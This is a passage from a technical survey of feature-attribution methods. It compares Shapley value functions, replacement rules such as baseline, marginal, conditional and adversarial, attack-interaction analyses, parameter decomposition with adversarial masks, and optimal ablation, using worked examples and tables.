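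A stricter value function sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the class and to 0 otherwise. In both examples, x1 then gets 1 and x2 gets 0. In every model, a feature's score is positive if the feature is relevant and 0 otherwise. Fixing more features can't undo a guarantee, so no contribution is negative. A relevant feature contributes 1 when it joins the rest of an abductive explanation that contains it, so its score is positive. An irrelevant feature scores 0 because any feature that turns a coalition that doesn't guarantee the class into one that does must belong to some abductive explanation.

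This change has very different effects on the three models from the start of the section.

| Model | Shapley values with 0 as the replacement | Size of the smallest flipping set | Shapley values when v(S) records whether S guarantees the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of four bits | 0 for each bit | 1 | 1/4 for each bit |
| Ten redundant detectors | 1/10 for each detector | 10 | 1/10 for each detector |
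| Exact set of five among 20 | 1/77,520 for each of the five, −1/232,560 for each of the others | 5 | 1/5 for each of the five, 0 for each of the others |

In the exact-set model, a coalition guarantees the class if it contains at least one member of F, because it is then impossible to change all five. The five features therefore act like five redundant detectors. For the ten detectors and the three-feature model, 0 is already the replacement most likely to flip the class, so the scores stay the same.

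The stricter function has two drawbacks. Computing v(S) for even one coalition requires proving that no change to the other features flips the class, which is as hard as ruling out a flipping set. The scores also no longer depend on how rare a flip is, so the rise from 1/77,520 to 1/5 helps someone worried about sabotage but would mislead someone planning for random sensor failures.

### Whether coalition sizes deserve equal weight

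Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, accept averaging but object to weighting all coalition sizes equally. If Δⱼ(i) is the mean contribution of feature i to coalitions of j − 1 other features, the Shapley value is the plain mean of Δ₁(i), ..., Δₙ(i). They argue that some sizes may be more informative than others. They attribute the equal weights to the efficiency axiom and point out that a ranking doesn't need it, since multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. But such a multiplication also leaves the weights equal, so the argument shows only that the total doesn't matter for a ranking, and justifying unequal weights requires a test.

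Their test measures how quickly the top-ranked features recover the prediction. It ranks features by the absolute size of their scores, reveals them one at a time and adds up the errors:

$$\mathrm{AUP}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|\,f(x)-E[f(X)\mid \text{values of the top } k \text{ features}]\,\big|$$

A lower total is better, and with two features it depends only on which one comes first. Kwon and Zou studied two linear models of normally distributed features, each with correlations of 0.2 and 0.6. In all four cases, the Shapley value put the wrong feature first for some inputs, and the region of such inputs was larger at the higher correlation.

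One of their models, f = 1.5x1 + x2 with a correlation of 0.6, shows how this happens. At the input (1, −2) the prediction is −0.5. Someone who knows only x1 expects 2.1, an error of 2.6. Someone who knows only x2 expects −3.8, an error of 3.3. x1 therefore does better on the test, but x2 has the Shapley value of larger magnitude, −3.2 against 2.7 for x1.

It is debatable whether the Shapley value is wrong here. The two features move the prediction in opposite directions, and x2 moves it further. The test instead favors the feature whose partial prediction is closer to the final one. With two features, ranking by single removal also always gives the best order on this test, because removing x1 leaves the prediction based on x2 alone.

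Kwon and Zou also ranked features by Shapley value, single removal and single restoration in linear models with 100 equally correlated features. The Shapley value did not give the lowest total at either correlation. WeightedSHAP therefore learns from data how much weight to give each coalition size. On several real datasets, its top features recovered the model's predictions better than the Shapley value's top features did.

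Changing the weights would help with parity, where putting all the weight on the largest coalitions gives every bit a score of 1. It would do little for the exact set of five. A feature in F can join 3,876 coalitions of fifteen others, and only one of them matters, so the feature's score is 1/3,876 even with all the weight on that size. Weighting by size can't give the decisive coalition more weight than the others of the same size.

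### The tests that favour each approach

Researchers who average over coalitions usually judge a method by its distance from exact Shapley values, by how well it predicts outputs on random masks, or by how fast its top features recover the prediction. A rare flip hardly affects any of these measures. For the exact-set model, predicting that the class never changes is correct for 1,048,575 of the 1,048,576 coalitions. A test on 1,000 masks drawn with equal probability, as in the ProxySPEX experiments, would find no error in that prediction 99.9% of the time. A recovery test that replaces missing features with 0 is no better at exposing the flip, because it covers only one coalition of each size. Every ranking gets a perfect result unless it puts all five members of F last.

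Researchers who search for a coalition that changes the class measure confirmed flips, the number of features changed or the distance the input has to move. One success is enough in these tests, so reporting F would get a perfect score in the exact-set model, although F is only one coalition in a million. Huang and Marques-Silva's definition of relevance also favours searches. By the duality between contrastive and abductive explanations, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to a minimal flipping set, so a complete list of those sets contains exactly the relevant features.

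When Hsieh and colleagues measured how small a change to the chosen features could flip the class, averages from a single regression beat a simple greedy search, even though the greedy search more closely resembles the test. This result is more informative than a win for the greedy search would have been, because the regression's advantage didn't come from the design of the test.

### Averages that describe an attack

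An average can also describe a change that a search has already found. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked image classifiers and measured which interactions between parts of the image had changed. They split the Shapley interaction index of a pair according to the size of the coalition it joins:

$$I(i,j)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m=0}^{n-2} I^{(m)}(i,j)$$

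Here I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) is the pair's mean discrete derivative over coalitions of m other features. Ren and colleagues call m the order of the interaction. This is a third meaning of "order", after the number of features in the scored group (always two here) and the number of inputs that must change together. For x2 and x3 in the three-feature model, the interaction is 0 at m = 0 and −1 at m = 1, and the mean of the two is the familiar −1/2.

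The attacks used projected gradient descent and could change each pixel value by up to 32/255 of its range. The main targets were six types of network trained on ImageNet, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version (one trained on attacked images). The value function was the log-probability of the correct class. In a standard ResNet-18, interactions with fewer than half of the other features present decreased only a little under attack, but at m = 0.95n the average interaction fell from 0.01 to −0.059.

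The output equals the separate effects of single features plus a weighted sum of these interactions. The weight of I⁽ᵐ⁾ is (n − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)), so an interaction at m = 0.95n counts only about a twentieth as much as one at m = 0. Even with these weights, Ren and colleagues found that attacks on standard networks worked mainly through interactions with large contexts. In adversarially trained networks, small and medium contexts accounted for more of the damage. They suggest that these networks learn local patterns specific to one class, such as a peacock's body, which an attacker can't easily assemble into the global pattern of another class, such as a bicycle.

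Part of the main result follows from the set-up. An attack changes pixels all over the image, so a small coalition keeps only a few of the changed pixels, while a large one keeps nearly all of them. The paper's theoretical argument depends on this difference. The measurements therefore show at which coalition sizes an attack takes effect, but they are weaker evidence that complex patterns are inherently fragile.

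Another experiment is similarly ambiguous. Replacing a random 30% of an attacked image's pixels with the average of their neighbours restored the correct class for 44% of attacked images in the standard ResNet-18. Masking one square covering a quarter of the image restored it for only 7%. Ren and colleagues attribute the recovery to the loss of interactions with large contexts. But replacing pixels also removes part of the attack, and each attack had stopped as soon as it succeeded, so a small disturbance may have been enough to reverse it.

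Wang and colleagues, from the same research group, combined the approaches differently in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021). An attack can succeed with a smaller change when it can alter more regions of an image, and they used Shapley values to divide this reduction among the regions. For example, suppose an attacker must lower a score by 12, and each unit of change lowers it by 3 in region A and by 4 in region B. The Euclidean length of the change needed is 4 with A alone, 3 with B alone and 2.4 with both. If the analyst sets the length at 6 when neither region can change, the reductions are 2 for A alone, 3 for B alone and 3.6 for both, and the Shapley values are 1.3 for A and 2.3 for B.

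Each value in this average comes from a search, so an attack that misses a smaller change distorts the scores. The scores also depend on the value chosen for the empty coalition, where no attack is possible. If that value is 10 instead of 6, the scores become 3.3 and 4.3.

### Random and adversarial masks inside a network

Parameter decomposition, a method for studying the internal parts of neural networks, offers a direct comparison between random and adversarial removal. It splits a network's weight matrices into simple pieces, called subcomponents, and identifies the few that the network needs for each input. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), published in 2025, tests this selection by removing the other subcomponents at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which also looks for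 the most damaging removals.

Both methods train a second network to give every subcomponent c a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each input. They then multiply the subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays in full, while one with an importance of 0 can be scaled by any factor from 0 to 1, depending on r_c. Ideally, the output stays about the same for every choice of r. The important subcomponents would then resemble an abductive explanation, since they would guarantee the output whatever happened to the rest.

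Nobody can test every choice of the masks r_c. SPD draws each r_c uniformly at random, while VPD also uses gradient ascent to find values that change the output as much as possible. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unimportant pieces each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity, in equal numbers. Under random masks, their sum is typically about 0.3 away from zero. Keeping only the positive pieces raises the sum to 50.

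The same example shows how an adversary can be too strong. Networks can store more circuits than they have neurons, and the inactive circuits add small amounts of noise that normally cancel. An adversary could choose masks to fit the noise on one input, making circuits the network isn't using look important. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same r for a whole batch of inputs, so that it has to find systematic faults. In training, they give the random and adversarial errors equal weight. The random masks keep training from stalling early on and from neglecting ordinary cases in favor of the worst ones.

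The best evidence about the change of masks comes from a control run that left out the adversarial error but was otherwise trained identically. Comparing VPD with SPD directly wouldn't isolate the effect of the masks, because VPD also makes other changes, such as penalizing subcomponents that the network needs too often. Adding the adversarial error greatly improved the decomposition's predictions when r was small, that is, when the supposedly unimportant subcomponents were almost gone. Without it, Bushnaq and colleagues could find masks that made the output worse than random.

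The improvement falls well short of a guarantee. The network is a language model with 67 million parameters, and the decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 active at each position in a text. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output moved from the original as they gave the adversary more steps, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

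| Steps of adversarial optimisation | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Giving equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so with 160 steps the adversary does more damage than that. Even with random masks, the model predicts text only as well as it did after 27% of its original training.

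A separate experiment shows how easily an incomplete explanation can pass a test that uses random masks. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found that six subcomponents were enough to produce "her" by themselves, but they needed 150 when the result also had to hold under random and adversarial masks.

| Explanation | Only the chosen subcomponents kept | Random masks on the rest | Adversarial masks on the rest |
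|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The entries are probabilities of "her". Under random masks, the probability is even higher than in the full model, so the six subcomponents seem to explain the prediction well. The adversarial masks show that this result depends on how the other subcomponents are masked, since some of them support different words. The experiment doesn't show what SPD would have found, because neither kind of mask was used to choose the six.

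The adversarial test was designed to expose this kind of failure, so it needs independent support. Some comes from a second prompt, "< u , v >", where the model has to close the bracket. Removing a group of attention subcomponents from the original model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same group from their explanation. With adversarial masks on the rest, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015. With only the chosen subcomponents kept, it stayed near 1, so the group wrongly appeared unnecessary.

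Bushnaq and colleagues want robust explanations mainly so that they can combine them. If one set of subcomponents guarantees the output on one input and another set does so on a second, their union guarantees both, because it contains each set in full. Success under most random masks doesn't ensure this, since the union could be one of the exceptions. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which removals someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model, and on which inputs. For example, an engineer who deletes a model's knowledge of biology applies one mask to every text, and that mask is very unlikely to match the noise on any particular text.

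## Which values replace the features that are changed

A method that removes features has to choose which ones to remove and what to put in their place. Most of the small models above use 0 as the replacement, so the choice of replacement doesn't affect the comparison. In practice, methods that average over coalitions usually take replacement values from data, while methods that search for a flip use whatever values cause one. Some disagreements between the two kinds of method therefore come from the replacement values and would remain even if both tested the same subsets.

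### Baseline, marginal, conditional and adversarial replacement

Let x_S be the original values of the features in coalition S, let −S be the other features, and let X be a record drawn at random from the data. The main options are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{baseline:}\quad & v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{-S})\\
\text{marginal:}\quad & v(S)=E\big[f(x_S,\,X_{-S})\big]\\
\text{conditional:}\quad & v(S)=E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]\\
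\text{adversarial:}\quad & v(S)=\min_{z}\,f(x_S,\,z_{-S})
\end{aligned}$$

The baseline b is one fixed input, such as an all-grey image. Marginal replacement copies the missing values from random records, whether or not they fit the kept values. Conditional replacement uses only records that match the kept values. Adversarial replacement uses the values that lower the output most. If f is 1 for the original class and 0 for any other, the adversarial v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the original class and 0 otherwise.

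Many of the samplers described earlier choose replacement values differently. Gevaert and Saeys classify KernelSHAP as marginal and WeightedSHAP as conditional. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method draws missing values uniformly. QII draws each feature separately from the data, which also removes the dependence among the missing features.

Conditional replacement requires the distribution of the missing features given the kept ones, which analysts usually don't know and have to approximate (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026).

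Taking replacement values only from records that match the fixed features can produce uninformative scores. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a record whose every value is unique in the data. Once the analyst fixes any one feature, the only match is the record itself. The first feature fixed in each order therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same Shapley value, whatever the model does. Including near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

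An analyst can also choose replacement values for their effect on the model's output and still average over coalitions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight Shapley variants, including two that do this. One takes replacements from a search for inputs that produce a desired output, and the other from records whose outputs fall in a chosen range.

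### A copied feature

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example where the choice between marginal and conditional replacement determines whether a feature counts as relevant at all. The model is f = x1, where x1 is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and x2 always equals x1. At the input (1,1), the value functions are as follows.

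| Replacement | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Adversarial, any values | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial, only inputs that occur in the data | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The difference between marginal and conditional replacement comes from the coalition {2}. Marginal replacement draws x1 at random, so the expected output is 1/2. Conditional replacement draws x1 from records where x2 is 1, and x1 is always 1 in those records. Knowing x2 therefore gives the same expected output as knowing x1, so the two features share the credit equally even though the model ignores x2. The baseline matters too, since a baseline of 1 would give both features a score of 0.

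The choice of replacement values also affects flipping sets. If the analyst can use any values, changing x1 to 0 in the input (1,1) flips the class, so {1} is the only minimal flipping set and x2 has no influence order. But this produces (0,1), which never occurs in the data. If altered inputs must occur in the data, the only alternative is (0,0), so the only minimal flipping set is {1,2} and both features have order 2.

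### Fidelity to the model or to the data

Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional scores wrong. They distinguish the properties of a person or object from the numbers someone enters into the model. Age and income may go together in the population, but entering a different age leaves the income entry as it was. To measure what the inputs in S do, the analyst should therefore set them and let the others vary as they normally would, which amounts to marginal replacement:

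$$E\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=E\big[f(x_S,\,X_{-S})\big]$$

The "do" marks values that someone sets rather than observes. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and approximated them with marginal ones. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectations are the right definition, and that researchers who try to bring them closer to the conditional ones are making SHAP worse.

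Giving x2 a score of 1/4 is consistent with the dummy axiom, which applies to v, not f. Learning x2 changes the expected output, so x2 isn't a dummy in v. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional replacement gave the other seven nonzero scores. They warn that such scores could lead a fairness reviewer to think a model uses a feature it ignores. They recommend a fixed baseline, which gives unused features a score of 0.

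Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows how correlation enters the scores. For a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional Shapley value of x1 is

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2)$$

The marginal value is β₁x₁. If β₁ is 0, the conditional formula still gives x₁ a score of ρβ₂x₁/2. In the example based on Kwon and Zou's model, this formula produces the scores 2.7 and −3.2, while marginal replacement would give 1.5 and −2, which are the two terms of the model.

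Rozenfeld also shows that with two features, the conditional scores are the average of the scores under two causal assumptions, that x1 caused x2 and that x2 caused x1. In the copied-feature example, the feature assumed to be the cause would get the full 1/2, so each feature averages 1/4. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional replacement treats correlation as causation and that analysts should avoid it. But this objection applies only if the reader takes the scores as causal. The score for x2 accurately measures how much x2 reveals about the output.

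Researchers who know the causal links between features can include them in the Shapley calculation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) models how setting one feature changes others in the real world, whereas Janzing and colleagues consider only effects on the model's output.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional replacement in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They object that marginal replacement runs the model on inputs unlike any in its training data, where its outputs may be meaningless. Rozenfeld gives the example of someone under 16 with a driving licence, but regards such inputs as a practical problem that analysts can at least partly fix.

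Marginal scores can also hide a bias. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data and had similar conditional Shapley values, but the average marginal value of sex fell to zero after retraining. A network can use other features in place of sex, just as a model can use x2 in place of x1 in the copied-feature data. The models f = x1 and f = x2 give the same output on all of that data, but marginal replacement credits only the feature in the formula.

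In another test, Frye and colleagues generated records with 20 features that were all close to 0 or all close to 1. In 1% of the records, the first five features took the opposite value, and a tree-based detector identified these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five features. Marginal replacement failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional replacement failed far less often. The marginal errors arise because mixing a record near 0 with one near 1 creates new outliers. But Frye and colleagues had generated the data, so they could sample the true conditional distributions, which an analyst with real data can't do.

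They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features from survey data on drug use, then used Shapley values to divide the gain in accuracy among the features. The results agreed with the conditional scores of a single fixed model. Conditional scores therefore show which features help predict the outcome, at least when the model is accurate.

The right choice depends on what the analyst wants to know. Marginal replacement shows how changing a feature's value would affect the prediction, while conditional replacement shows what knowing that value reveals about the prediction. Neither score for sex is enough for an audit of sex discrimination, because the marginal score can miss the model's use of a proxy for sex, and the conditional score can be the same whether the model uses sex itself or a proxy.

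Researchers still disagree about which values should replace the changed features. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal scores can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that baseline and marginal scores put too much weight on the model's algebraic form. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard, although Rozenfeld had rejected it less than two years earlier.

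Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice affects people who use the scores. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with one of the eight variants or no explanation. None of the variants made their decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but explanations made them more confident. No variant was best on all the standard automated measures. The study left out causal variants because they were too demanding for systems that must respond within milliseconds.

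### Replacement values and interactions

The replacement values also affect which features appear to interact. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, classify explanation methods by their replacement rule and by how much of the higher-order interactions they include. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) is a statistical technique that splits a function into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair and so on:

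$$f_S(x)=F_S(x)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}f_T(x)$$

Here F_S(x) is the model's output after baseline, marginal or conditional replacement of the features outside S. For a single input, F_S(x) is v(S), so these terms are the Möbius coefficients of v.

A feature's pure effect is its score from single restoration, which leaves out its interactions with other features. Its full effect is its score from single removal, which includes them all. The Shapley value is a partial effect because it includes a share of each interaction. The table applies the framework to the copied-feature example, with the scores of x1 and x2 in that order.

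| Replacement | Pure effects | Shapley values | Full effects | Interaction of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 | −1/2 |

With conditional replacement, the two features have a negative interaction even though the model uses only one of them, because they are redundant in the data. Readers therefore need to know the replacement rule before concluding from a negative interaction that a model treats two features as substitutes, as the three-feature model does with x2 and x3.

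Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with three useful features and one noise feature. At a correlation of 0.9, conditional replacement gave all four features, including the noise, equally large pure effects. Their full effects were small because the other three could make up for any missing feature.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that conditional and marginal replacement give the same results when features are independent. If the model is also multilinear, meaning that it is a sum of products and no feature appears twice within a product, both match a baseline set at each feature's mean. The three-feature model is multilinear, so if its inputs are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2, all three rules give Shapley values of 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. A baseline of 0 gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

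PredDiff (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) removes features by conditional replacement, using a separate model to generate plausible values, and has to deal with interactions that come from the data. To measure the interaction between two groups of features in a classifier, it draws two sets of replacements and combines one group from the first set with the other group from the second. This breaks the link between the groups, so two groups with no interaction by the paper's definition score 0. Blücher and colleagues acknowledge that the combined inputs can be slightly unrealistic.

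The functional-ANOVA framework doesn't cover counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the output to change. Adversarial replacement doesn't fit its formulas either, because they average over a distribution that doesn't depend on the model, whereas adversarial values depend on it. With adversarial replacement, the scores for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of their separate scores, even though the additivity axiom still holds for v. For example, the models x1 and 1 − x1 can each fall to 0 when x1 is free to change, but their sum is always 1.

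### Unrealistic inputs as a means of deception

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a model's owner could exploit the unrealistic inputs that explanation methods create to hide discrimination. They built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender on realistic records but followed a harmless rule on the artificial inputs. They tested LIME, which fits a simple model to outputs on altered inputs, and SHAP on data about reoffending, violent crime and credit. They report that the explanations didn't flag race or gender as important.

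*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows with a simple mathematical example that, if all the data lie on the line x1 = x2, altering the model away from that line can change its SHAP values without changing any prediction on the data.

Searches for a set of features that flips the output have the same weakness if they can replace those features with any values. The four models below give the same outputs on the copied-feature data, (0,0) and (1,1), and differ only on inputs that never occur. The scores and flipping sets are for (1,1).

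| Model | Output at (0,1) | Output at (1,0) | Marginal Shapley values | Minimal flipping sets, any values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 0 | {1} |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1/2 | {2} |
| x1 AND x2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | {1}, {2} |
| x1 OR x2 | 1 | 1 | 1/4, 1/4 | {1,2} |

For all four models, conditional replacement gives Shapley values of 1/4 and 1/4, and a search restricted to the data gives the flipping set {1,2}. If the search is not restricted, the model's owner can change the flipping sets without reducing its accuracy. For example, choosing OR over AND makes the classifier seem harder to flip.

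Unrealistic inputs can create a flip, but they can't hide a flip between two realistic inputs. Suppose two realistic loan applications differ only in the applicant's race, and the model decides them differently. A complete search will find this flip regardless of how the model treats other inputs.

Not every search should be restricted to realistic inputs. If an attacker can submit any input, a flip at (0,1) is a real weakness that a restricted search would miss. A rejected loan applicant, however, can't use a change that no real person could make. Robustness-based explanations look for flips close to the original input, but a nearby input can still be unrealistic.

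### Optimal ablation

In 2024, Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the opposite of adversarial replacement, which is to use the value that harms the model least. They apply it to components inside a neural network, such as neurons or attention heads. Researchers often measure a component's importance by ablation, which means replacing its value and recording how much the output changes. Optimal ablation replaces the value with the constant

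$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ E\big[L\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)\big]$$

where M(X) is the original output, M_A(X,a) is the output when component A has the value a, and the loss L measures the difference.

Li and Janson argue that replacements other than optimal ablation delete the information a component carried and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a component's value is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the rest of the network squares it. The output is always 1, so the component carries no information the network needs. Replacing the value with 0, its mean, changes the output to 0 and makes the component look essential. Optimal ablation replaces it with 1 or −1, which leaves the output unchanged.

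Optimal ablation replaces a component's value with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. No other replacement that doesn't depend on the input can give a lower one, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. The constant has to be the same for many inputs, since for a single input the value that does the least harm is the original one. Optimal ablation therefore measures a component's importance for a task and can't be used to explain an individual prediction.

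Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2-small, a language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as replacing the value with zero, 17.7% as much as using values from other sentences and 33.0% as much as using the mean. Optimal ablation is bound to do the least damage, but the size of the differences suggests that spoofing accounts for most of the damage in the other methods.

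Counterfactual ablation takes a component's value from the same sentence with different names, which keeps most of the context intact. Its rankings had a rank correlation of 0.907 with those from optimal ablation, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth, but it is a useful comparison because it is designed to avoid unintended disruption to the model. It requires suitable pairs of sentences, which researchers can't construct for every task.

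Li and Janson then used optimal ablation to find circuits, small parts of a network that can perform a task by themselves. Their circuits were smaller and more accurate than those found with earlier replacements. The best constants depend on which other parts are missing, so a search that removes connections one at a time would have to recompute them at every step. Li and Janson instead developed a search that adjusts the circuit and the constants together.

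In parameter decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues have since applied the opposite test, using adversarial masks to look for the most damaging removal. The network needs a component's information if even the least harmful constant damages the output, and the component is irrelevant if even the most harmful value does no damage. A component that is always −1 or 1 and that the network squares meets neither condition, because fixing it at either value does no damage but setting it to 0 makes the network fail.
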